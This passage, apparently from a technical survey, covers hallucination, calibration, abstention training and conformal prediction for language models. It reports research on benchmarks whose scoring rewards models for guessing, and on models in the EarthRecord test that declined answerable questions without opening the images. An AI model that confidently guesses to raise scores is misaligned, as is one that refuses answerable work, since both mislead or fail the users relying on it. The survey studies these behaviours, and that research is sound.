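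In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) call a question unfamiliar if the pretrained model answers it badly, rather than measuring a distance. For trivia questions, they sample 12 answers and count the wrong ones. This works only when the researchers already have the correct answers.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, estimate how often a pretrained model should invent facts. They consider facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, and assume that the training text contains no errors. If a fifth of these facts appear exactly once in the training text, the model should be wrong at least about a fifth of the time. The argument builds on an estimate by Alan Turing: the share of a sample that consists of things seen only once approximates the probability that the next thing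 will be new. With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate is at least

s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of facts seen once, E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to a question and N is the number of training examples. For birthdays, E is 364. With s = 0.2, the bound is 0.18 − δ for 100 million examples but only 0.08 − δ for one million.

The last term, δ, measures a weak form of miscalibration. It compares the probabilities that the model and the training distribution give to the texts the model rates as likely. A model can avoid errors if δ is large, for example by answering "I don't know" to everything. Kalai and colleagues therefore consider such errors inevitable only for pretrained models that match their training text closely. A program that answers from a table and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" to everything else, would make no such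 errors.

### What each expression of ignorance measures

The most direct signal of whether a model knows an answer is the probability it assigns to the answer's words. This probability measures how likely that exact wording is to come next, so it can be low even when the model strongly favors the answer. If a model divides a probability of 0.9 equally among three phrasings of one answer, each phrasing gets only 0.3. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because the answer is a single letter. On such questions, the pretrained version of OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated, but its calibration was worse after reinforcement learning, a form of fine-tuning that makes rewarded answers more probable.

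Agreement among repeated answers measures how stable the answer is. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, told it to answer only if it knew, and got three different dates, all wrong. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* interprets such incompatible answers as a sign that the model has no stable belief. But answers can also repeat and still be wrong. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", the same model answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. Repeated answers come from one set of weights, so they can share an error, just as the members of an ensemble can.

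When a language model states its confidence as a percentage, it generates the number as text, so the number measures confidence only as far as training has tied it to the chance of being right. Ordinary hedges such as "probably" are an even weaker measure. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, and the degree of hedging separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of only 0.56. Some questions referred to something they didn't include. When models answered these anyway, they mentioned the missing context or their assumption in only 27 of 471 cases.

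Researchers can also compute a score from a model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes a question. Typically they train a small classifier to predict from these numbers whether the answer will be correct. The score may use information that doesn't appear in the answer, but the classifier is also trained on a limited range of questions and may fail on other kinds.

Whether a model declines to answer depends on its instructions and training as well as its knowledge. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) gave models neutral evidence and different hints about the answer. When a user insisted on a claim, gpt-oss declined 41.3 percentage points more often than it did without a hint. When the hint was a confident earlier statement by the assistant, Gemma declined 31.9 points less often than it did without one. The insisting user also asked for confirmation,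 so some of gpt-oss's extra refusals may mean only that it could not confirm the claim.

A model can also detect that a question lacks necessary information and answer anyway. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports that frontier models declined only 18.6 to 41.4% of such questions. After reinforcement learning aimed at this problem, a Qwen3 model detected that information was missing in 77.8% of them but declined only 63.6%.

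### Fall-back answers after fine-tuning

Kang and colleagues trace confident errors to the fine-tuning data. If the pretrained model has no useful information about a fine-tuning question, it cannot easily learn to link that question to its answer. It can still reduce its training penalty by learning which kinds of answer usually accompany unfamiliar questions. It therefore learns a "blind guess", the single distribution of answers with the lowest total penalty over all the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples. They hypothesize that the model returns to this guess when it later receives other unfamiliar questions.

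Researchers fine-tuned two copies of Llama2 7B, a model from 2023, on multiple-choice questions. In the first copy's training data, the correct answers were spread evenly over A to D. In the second's, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were only B or C, in equal numbers. As test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached 25% for each letter, and the second model's approached 50% each for B and C.

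A second experiment fine-tuned models on trivia questions with three different sets of labels. The model trained on the true answer to every question gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. The model trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions gave that reply more often as the questions became less familiar. The third model was trained on just as many "I don't know" labels, but on randomly chosen questions, and it declined about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones. Refusals in the fine-tuning data therefore help only if they are paired with questions the model cannot answer.

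This resembles the drift of ordinary networks towards the best constant prediction, except that an ordinary network's constant reflects all its training data, while a fine-tuned language model's fallback answer reflects only the unfamiliar examples. Developers can change those examples, but they first have to find out what the pretrained model has learned. The experiments drew the test questions from the same source as the fine-tuning questions, so they do not show how a model answers entirely new types of questions.

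Rewards can also determine how a model responds to unfamiliar questions. Kang and colleagues gave +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, so a random guess among four choices earned −1.75 on average. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when declining also earned −3, but declined when doing so earned 0.

### When guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests of language models reward guessing. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess never scores lower than "I don't know". Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. Developers select models by such scores, so a model that guesses has an advantage over one that answers "I don't know".

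Their remedy is to state a penalty in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If an answer has a probability p of being correct, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only if p is greater than t, so t is the threshold at which guessing starts to pay.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score, p = 0.6 | Expected score, p = 0.8 | Expected score, p = 0.95 |
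|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

The rule is the same as in Kalai and Kanade's model of abstention when their penalty α equals 1 − t. Stating the threshold matters because the right amount of caution depends on the use. For example, a wrong guess about an acronym does less harm than a wrong guess about a lift's load limit.

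*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested the proposal on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with 4,326 short factual questions. It compared each model's ordinary answers with those it gave under a safeguard in which the model answers twice, compares the two answers and declines if they are inconsistent.

Suppose a model gives the right answer with a probability of 0.6 on each attempt and otherwise picks from a great many wrong ones. Two attempts agree about 36% of the time, and the shared answer is almost always right. If the model answers only when two attempts agree, its accuracy falls from 60% to 36%, which lowers its score on an ordinary test that counts only correct answers. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one and no answer scores zero, the same rule raises the average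 score from 0.20 to 0.36.

The experiment had the same pattern. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard reduced errors but also accuracy. When the question stated the scoring rule, the safeguard raised every model's score at penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for a wrong answer. At a penalty of 0, the instructions forbade declining, so each model chose the better of its two answers instead. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by refusing every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the attempted answers were right.

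These results show which behaviour each scoring rule favours, but not that developers who adopted the new rule would produce better models. Kang and colleagues' reward experiment makes this plausible, since only the reward for declining differed between its two conditions. Neither account covers every confident error. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) proposes that a model often answers a different question from the user's, for example by filling in a missing detail or accepting a false premise. Such a model could be well informed about the question it answers, and a confidence score for that answer would not reveal the error.

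### Training models to decline

A natural way to train a model to abstain is to give it a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error and c for declining, with c between 0 and 1. The best policy is then to attempt a problem only if the chance of success exceeds c. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that standard reinforcement learning often fails to reach this policy. In a maze task with an easy safe exit, the trained program always took the exit at every tested value of c from 0.3 upwards, and almost stopped using it at c = 0.1.

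The cause is that the training signal fades as one outcome becomes nearly certain. Arora and colleagues' method, GracefulRL, instead maximises

(1 − c) log P(success) + c log(1 − P(error))

The first term falls without limit as success becomes less likely, so training still pushes the policy to solve problems even when it rarely succeeds. Suppose a policy declines with probability 0.98 and has a 0.01 probability each of success and error. With c = 0.4, the derivative of the standard objective with respect to the raw score for success is 0.006, compared with 0.594 for GracefulRL.

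The new objective has a slightly different solution from the old one. If attempts at a problem succeed with a fixed probability s below c, setting the derivative to zero shows that the model should still attempt it with probability (1 − c)/(1 − s). With c = 0.8 and s = 0.2, the model should try 25% of the time, whereas under the original reward it should never try. The error rate on such a problem is then 1 − c, or 20%.

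Arora and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on mathematics problems, adding a sentence to each problem that requested one of five levels of caution. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, models trained with rewards only for success had an error rate of 79.1%. The most cautious setting (c = 0.8) reduced this to 8.9%, while the share of solved problems fell by 3.1 percentage points. If the comparison model attempted every problem, the cautious one solved about 18% and was right in two thirds of its attempts. That accuracy is much higher than the comparison model's, but below the 80% that the value of c suggests.

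They also compared GracefulRL with RLCR, a method that trains a model to state a confidence q along with its answer. RLCR's reward is

r − (r − q)²

where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is a Brier penalty, so the best q is the true probability of being correct, p, and the expected reward is then p². The model therefore gains by being both accurate and honest about its accuracy. To make it abstain, the researchers discarded answers with a q below some threshold. GracefulRL solved more problems at a lower error rate.

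Fine-tuning can also damage calibration on questions that a model always answers. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, observe that calibration is often best early in fine-tuning, after which further training raises confidence a lot but accuracy only a little. Their method, EUA-Cal, uses validation data to choose an early copy of the model to save. It then trains with two penalties added to the usual one. The first keeps predictions close to those of the early copy, and the second keeps them close to probabilities based on how similar an example's early features are to each class's average features.

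If the early copy gave the correct answer a probability of 0.7 and the first extra penalty has a weight of 0.2, the best prediction for that answer drops from 1 to (1 + 0.2 × 0.7)/1.2 = 0.95. If the early copy was nearly certain of the correct answer, the best prediction stays close to 1.

Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and evaluated it on three other multiple-choice sets to test how the method performs when the questions change. The table gives the expected calibration error in percentage points, with results on ARC-Easy for comparison. IB-EDL is a version of evidential deep learning.

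| Test questions | Plain fine-tuning | IB-EDL | EUA-Cal | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, EUA-Cal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 6.54 | 2.53 | 1.67 | 92.81% | 92.72% |
| ARC-Challenge | 18.25 | 11.14 | 9.25 | 79.81% | 77.59% |
| SciQ | 6.72 | 3.17 | 2.50 | 92.43% | 92.17% |
| CommonsenseQA | 25.42 | 16.05 | 12.48 | 72.07% | 73.11% |

EUA-Cal roughly halved the calibration error on ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA, and more than halved it on SciQ, where ordinary evidential learning had a slightly lower error (2.32). It lowered accuracy on ARC-Challenge by 2.2 points. Its calibration error on CommonsenseQA was still seven times that on ARC-Easy. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence on CommonsenseQA was about 86%, while its accuracy was 73%. Every question listed the correct answer among its options, so the test provides little evidence about how the model handles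 questions it should decline to answer.

### Frontier models in 2026

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics that subtracts a point for each wrong answer but not for a refusal. Scores can range from −100 to 100. When the test launched in November 2025, the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, and only three models scored above zero.

Scores have since risen sharply. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revision from October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The revision lowered most models' scores by removing questions that had become too easy, so the comparison with 2025 if anything understates the progress. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists the test as one of nine in the company's general ranking of models,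 so at least one prominent ranking now includes a penalty for wrong answers, as Kalai and colleagues had recommended.

The leading models reach their scores in different ways. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and its score of 46 implies that it got about 22% of the questions wrong and declined or only partly answered the other 10%. Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all questions a model did not get right, which is about 69% for Fable 5.1. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 11%, which together with its score implies that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. With no penalty for wrong answers, Fable 5.1 would lead by 68 to 59. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, Fable 5.1 would score about 2 and Carbon about 45.

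Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Its net score is not among the top three, so it answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly. A low hallucination rate alone is therefore a poor measure of usefulness, and a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

*EarthRecord* (2026) asks models to answer questions about changes in land use using satellite images and software tools, and always allows the answer "insufficient evidence". This answer is correct for 12 questions, and ten models gave it in at least 30 of 36 runs. But some models also gave it, wrongly, for many questions that had an answer. The next table covers 41 questions that require a map. The last two columns are shares of all runs, calculated from the first two.

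| Model | Declined | Right when it answered | Right overall | Wrong overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 46.3% | 92.4% | 50% | 4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.5% | 98.0% | 41% | 1% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 66.7% | 85.4% | 28% | 5% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 8.1% | 77.9% | 72% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 8.9% | 75.9% | 69% | 22% |

GPT-6 Astra was almost never wrong, but it got far fewer questions right than GPT-6 Sol. Under the scoring rule above, Astra's caution gives it the higher score only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 1.6 points, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.61.

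The cautious models declined many questions without looking carefully at the evidence. On the wider set of questions that require recognising something in an image, the three models usually declined after two or three tool uses, mostly without opening an image. When they answered, they typically used tools five to ten times. Astra declined 25 of these questions in all three of its attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those correctly every time. Claude Opus 5.5 did the same for 6 of the 19 questions that GPT-6.1 Sol always declined and 15 of the 28 that GPT-6.1 Terra always declined. These correct answers show that the evidence was sufficient, though they do not prove that the cautious models could have answered.

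## Testing uncertainty where there are no labels

The satellite questions have known answers, so researchers can count a model's needless refusals as well as its errors. Many unfamiliar inputs have no known answers, including the teapot and the unobserved space that Le and Zhi could judge only from pictures. Researchers therefore either measure something that does not require labels or create unfamiliar inputs whose labels they know.

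### What the usual scores measure

Most tests on unfamiliar inputs measure how well uncertainty scores separate them from familiar ones, usually by the area under the ROC curve (AUC or AUROC). Calculating the AUC requires knowing which set each input came from, but not its class. The result depends only on the order of the scores.

Calibration error, the Brier score and the log score all require labels. The log score is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the true answer. Unlike calibration error, the Brier and log scores also reward a model for telling easy inputs from hard ones.

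A model can rank unfamiliar inputs perfectly and still be badly calibrated on them. Suppose three models choose between two classes for 100 familiar and 100 unfamiliar inputs. All three get 99 of the familiar inputs and 50 of the unfamiliar ones right, and they differ only in their confidence.

| Model | Confidence, familiar | Confidence, unfamiliar | AUC | Calibration error | Brier score | Log score |
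|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.225 | 0.46 | 0.79 |
| B | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| C | 0.745 | 0.745 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.57 |

Model A detects every unfamiliar input, but it is wrong on half the inputs where its confidence is 0.95. Model C is perfectly calibrated over the whole mixture but cannot tell the two groups apart. Model B has the best Brier and log scores, and Model A has the worst.

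The Brier score and the log score treat rare events differently. If a model gives an event a probability of 0.01 and the event occurs, the Brier score is 1.96 and the log score is 4.6. With a probability of 0.0001, they are 2.00 and 9.2. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues warn in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) that the log score can overemphasise very small probabilities, while the Brier score can be insensitive to rare events.

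If the unfamiliar inputs belong to none of the classes a model was trained on, a researcher can still count every prediction on them as an error. Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria, then tested them on a mixture that also included sequences from 60 other classes. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of predictions made with at least 0.9 confidence were right. Adding more sequences from the other classes would lower this percentage without any change in the model.

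### Labelled images under increasing corruption

Blurring a photograph of a truck makes it less like the training images but leaves its label unchanged. Corrupted photographs therefore allow a direct test of calibration, as do the gap splits described earlier, which hold back labelled examples from one region. Ovadia and colleagues applied 16 types of corruption at five levels of intensity to test images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The table gives the median and upper quartile of expected calibration error across the corrupted sets.

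| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Every method became less well calibrated as the corruption increased, and good calibration on clean images did not usually carry over to corrupted ones. Ensembles were the most robust, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not help under medium or heavy corruption, so the ensembles' advantage did not come simply from size.

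The ranking of methods varied with the data and the measure. Mean-field variational inference did best on rotated and shifted handwritten digits, but it was hard to get working on larger tasks. In a test on advertising clicks, where the researchers replaced some categories with random ones, temperature scaling raised the ordinary network's median calibration error from 0.097 to 0.113. The ensemble had the best median Brier score in that test, but its calibration error of 0.100 was no better than the ordinary network's.

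*probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library, uses it to compare many methods on ImageNet, and also finds that the best method depends on the task. In selective prediction, where a model abstains on its most uncertain inputs and researchers measure its accuracy on the rest, a single ordinary network was highly competitive. Ensembles and several other methods clearly beat it at detecting images very unlike the training data. Evidential networks were among the weakest methods in both tests. Both tests measure how well a method ranks inputs by uncertainty, not whether its uncertainty estimates are calibrated.

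Two methods can give almost identical intervals on familiar inputs and very different ones elsewhere. Haußmann and colleagues use simple examples to demonstrate Gaussian processes, Bayesian neural networks, conformal prediction and repulsive ensembles, whose members are trained to differ from one another. They warn that most methods are calibrated only if the training and test data come from the same distribution, and that the choice of method determines whether reported uncertainty rises after a shift.

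A test on familiar inputs cannot show which method gives the right interval width far from the data. If many observations with a noise standard deviation of 0.1 cover part of the input range, a squared-exponential Gaussian process with a prior variance of 1 and a conformal predictor with a fixed margin would both give 95% intervals of about ±0.2 there. Many length scales away, the Gaussian process's interval would widen to ±1.97, while the conformal predictor's would stay at ±0.2. A Bayesian network's interval width there depends on its features and prior, and a repulsive ensemble's depends on how strongly training separates its members.

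### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction adds a margin of error to any model's output. It guarantees a chosen rate of coverage, which is the share of intervals that contain the true answer. For 90% coverage of a numerical quantity, the basic procedure has four steps.

1. Train the model on part of the data and set aside m other examples for calibration.
2. Compute the size of the model's error on each calibration example.
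3. Sort the errors and take the k-th smallest, where k is 0.9(m + 1) rounded up.
4. For a new input, output the model's prediction plus or minus that error.

With 19 calibration examples, k is 18. If the new example is of the same kind as the calibration examples, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all the errors are sorted, so it has an 18/20, or 90%, chance of being among the 18 smallest. This is true even for a bad model, but its large errors make the intervals wide. With only eight calibration examples, k would be 9, and since there is no ninth error, the interval is unbounded.

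The formal requirement is exchangeability: every ordering of the calibration examples and the new one must be equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution meet this requirement. It generally fails when the new input comes from a region the calibration examples don't cover, or when measurements depend on each other.

Bahmani (2026), in *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling*, deals with such dependence when predicting stress in soft biological tissue. Each test stretches a sample step by step, so successive measurements are closely related. Treating every measurement as a separate example can therefore make the intervals too narrow. Bahmani instead treats the whole test as one example and uses its largest error for calibration, which gave larger margins.

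Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee is only an average over inputs. If a fifth of the inputs were hard, a method could cover 100% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones and still reach 90% overall. Hofman and colleagues used images that several people had labelled to test, for each image, whether the predicted set of classes contained at least 90% of the people's labels.

On the MiceBone image collection, four conformal methods had overall coverage of 89.9 to 90.4%, but only 74 to 79% of individual images passed the test. On synthetic data, overall coverage was again close to 90%, but only 61 to 64% passed.

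### When no calibration data are nearby

Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues showed in 2019 how to apply the reweighting described in the first section to conformal prediction, for cases where only the mix of inputs changes. Each example receives the weight

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

where p_old and p_new are the densities of inputs in the calibration data and in use. The new input also receives a weight, and the method treats its unknown error as infinite. The margin is then the smallest error for which the calibration examples with errors up to that size hold at least 90% of the total weight.

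Suppose there are 99 calibration examples, each with a weight of 1. The margin depends on the weight of the new input as follows.

| Weight of the new input | Total weight | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 90th smallest error |
| 5 | 104 | 94th smallest error |
| 11 | 110 | Largest error |
| 12 | 111 | Unbounded |

In the last row, the calibration examples together hold only 89.2% of the weight. If the new input comes from a region where the calibration data have zero density, its weight is infinite and the interval is always unbounded. A classifier would output the set of all classes.

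Without further assumptions, an unbounded interval is the right answer in a region with no data, because the data fit any values there equally well. Any bounded interval there could miss the true value every time. A method could still meet an overall guarantee of 90% if the region contained less than 10% of the new inputs, but it could not meet a guarantee for the region itself.

An extra assumption can make the interval finite. If the engineer assumes that the quantity changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, and a noise-free observation 3 units away is 5, the value must lie between −1 and 11. The engineer cannot use the data to confirm this limit on the rate of change inside the empty region.

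The weights can also cause errors, because the engineer usually has to estimate the two densities. A smooth estimate may give an empty region a small positive density, and the method may then return a bounded interval that the data do not support.

### Intervals at extreme inputs

Bahmani tested conformal prediction without such weights on inputs beyond the calibration range. The data came from a simulation of the human arterial wall with randomly varying material properties. A neural network predicted lower and upper limits for the stress at each strain (the amount of stretching), and the conformal step then moved both limits outward by a constant. The test samples underwent larger strains than any in the training or calibration data.

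The predictions stayed close to the true response for some distance beyond the data, probably because the network's design enforces known physical constraints. At very large strains, however, the intervals were narrower than the variation in the data. The spread of stresses grows with strain, and the calibration examples contain no information about its size beyond their range. For example, if the stresses follow a normal distribution and their standard deviation triples while the width of a 90% interval only doubles, coverage falls to about 73%.

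In *Conformalised Imprecise Inference for Robust Extrapolation Under Limited Data*, Chen and Ferson (2026) propose intervals that widen with distance from the data. Their method outputs a probability box, which gives, for each possible value, lower and upper limits on the probability that the outcome is below it. Like a credal set, a probability box does not specify a single exact distribution.

The method first measures the mismatch between the original model's predictions and the observed outcomes on calibration examples. It then fits two polynomials that enclose these mismatches as a function of distance from the centre of the data. It uses the midpoint between the two curves within the range of the training data and the upper curve beyond it. This value limits how far probability may move from the original prediction, measured as the amount of probability multiplied by the distance moved.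 If the original prediction puts all its probability on 10 and the limit is 2, up to 20% of the probability may move to 0.

Chen and Ferson split eight standard data sets by distance from the centre. They compared their method with a network that predicts a mean and a variance, and with the averaged predictions of a Bayesian network. The table gives coverage outside the training range for five of the data sets. The last column gives the average width of the probability box as a multiple of the range that contains the middle 90% of outcomes.

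| Data set | Mean and variance | Bayesian average | Chen and Ferson | Width of their box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht | 46% | 89% | 100% | 1.2 |
| Boston | 15% | 94% | 100% | 2.3 |
| Concrete | 62% | 99% | 100% | 13 |
| Power plant | 73% | 100% | 100% | 75 |
| Naval propulsion | 50% | 100% | 100% | 242 |

Complete coverage is unimpressive when the bounds are so wide. Bounds 242 times as wide as the usual range of outcomes are almost useless to an engineer, and on the naval data they were already 235 times as wide inside the training range. The Bayesian average covered at least 89% of the outcomes on every data set, so the improvement in coverage was often small. The results for Yacht and Boston are more useful because the bounds there were only moderately wider than the data.

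The method also depends on two assumptions about the unseen region. The first is that the width follows a polynomial beyond the farthest calibration example, where no data constrain it. The second is that distance from the centre of the data shows how unfamiliar an input is, although an input in an empty gap between two clusters would count as close.

### Judging epistemic uncertainty by regret

Researchers often test estimates of epistemic uncertainty by how well they detect unfamiliar inputs or select examples to label (active learning). In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) argue that neither task measures regret, the quantity many common estimates are meant to capture. Regret is the amount by which a model's expected penalty for an input exceeds that of the best possible prediction.

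Suppose people label an ambiguous photograph "cat" 90% of the time and "dog" otherwise, and a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.55. The model's expected Brier score is 0.425. A forecast of 0.9 would have an expected score of 0.18 because the photograph is ambiguous. The model's regret is the difference, 0.245. If only the predicted class counts, the regret is zero, because the model still chooses "cat".

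Each task has a different best possible score.

| Task | Best score for an input |
|---|---|
| Detecting unfamiliar inputs | Its density among unfamiliar inputs divided by its density among familiar ones |
| Choosing one example to label | The expected fall in the model's overall error after retraining |
| Selective prediction | The model's expected penalty |
| Identifying regret | The part of that penalty that a better model could avoid |

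The best detection score does not depend on the labels or on the number of training examples, whereas the regret of a suitable model shrinks as training data accumulate. Paplhám and colleagues constructed an example with one input variable in which every best score has an exact formula, then selected the 20% of inputs with the highest value of each score. The inputs chosen for selective prediction overlapped by at most 1% with those chosen for detection or active learning.

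Their main test removes the inputs with the highest estimated epistemic uncertainty, a few at a time, and measures the average regret of those that remain. The result is 0 for a perfect ordering and 1 for a random one. The calculation requires the true probabilities of the labels, so the researchers used images that several people had labelled. CIFAR-10H, for example, has about fifty labels for each CIFAR-10 test image.

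The table gives the correlation between the ranking of 14 methods on each task and their ranking by regret, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The middle column gives the median across five specialised image collections, and the last column is for estimating people's ages from their faces.

| Compared with the regret ranking | CIFAR-10H | Specialised images | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|
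| Detection of similar / very different images | 0.18 / 0.04 | 0.21 (one test) | 0.64 / 0.47 |
| Active learning | 0.18 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Selective prediction | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Regret after retraining with other random numbers | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.92 |

Doing well at detection was therefore weak evidence that a method estimated regret well, although the evidence was somewhat stronger for ages. The last row suggests that random variation in training does not explain the disagreement. The correlation also depends on the penalty. The first column uses the log score, but with the Brier score or simple accuracy, the correlation with detection on CIFAR-10H was between 0.22 and 0.53.

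Even the true regret was a poor guide to which examples to label. On the specialised images, choosing by regret was about as good as choosing at random, or worse. On the age data, it beat random choice, but standard scores generally did better than regret in both cases. An image can have high regret and still be so unusual that its label teaches the model little about other images. Hofman and colleagues also found that total uncertainty worked at least as well as epistemic uncertainty for choosing examples to label. These results are evidence against using active learning to test epistemic uncertainty, even though the two seem closely related.

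Selective prediction agreed with regret mainly because the inputs with the highest expected penalty usually also had the highest regret. Training networks on the full distribution of people's labels left less avoidable error, and the agreement weakened. On one collection of tree images, the correlation between the two rankings fell to 0.25.

Paplhám and colleagues also tested whether methods separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. They prove that if a system must limit both its expected penalty and its regret, the best rule abstains according to a weighted sum of the true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties. A second measure, the Pareto gap, compares a method's best weighted sums with this ideal, again on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1 (random). On the two collections where penalty and regret clearly differed, combining a typical method's two estimates reduced the gap by only 4% (to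 0.40) and 9% (to 0.28) compared with using its better single estimate.

The regret test needs several labels for every test input. It also counts errors from a badly chosen or badly trained model as epistemic, along with errors from too little data. The CIFAR-10H images come from the same source as the training images, so the results on them concern ambiguous inputs more than unfamiliar ones. Researchers could collect repeated labels for foggy or blurred photographs and measure regret on those too. Regret is undefined for the teapot because there is no best forecast to compare with.
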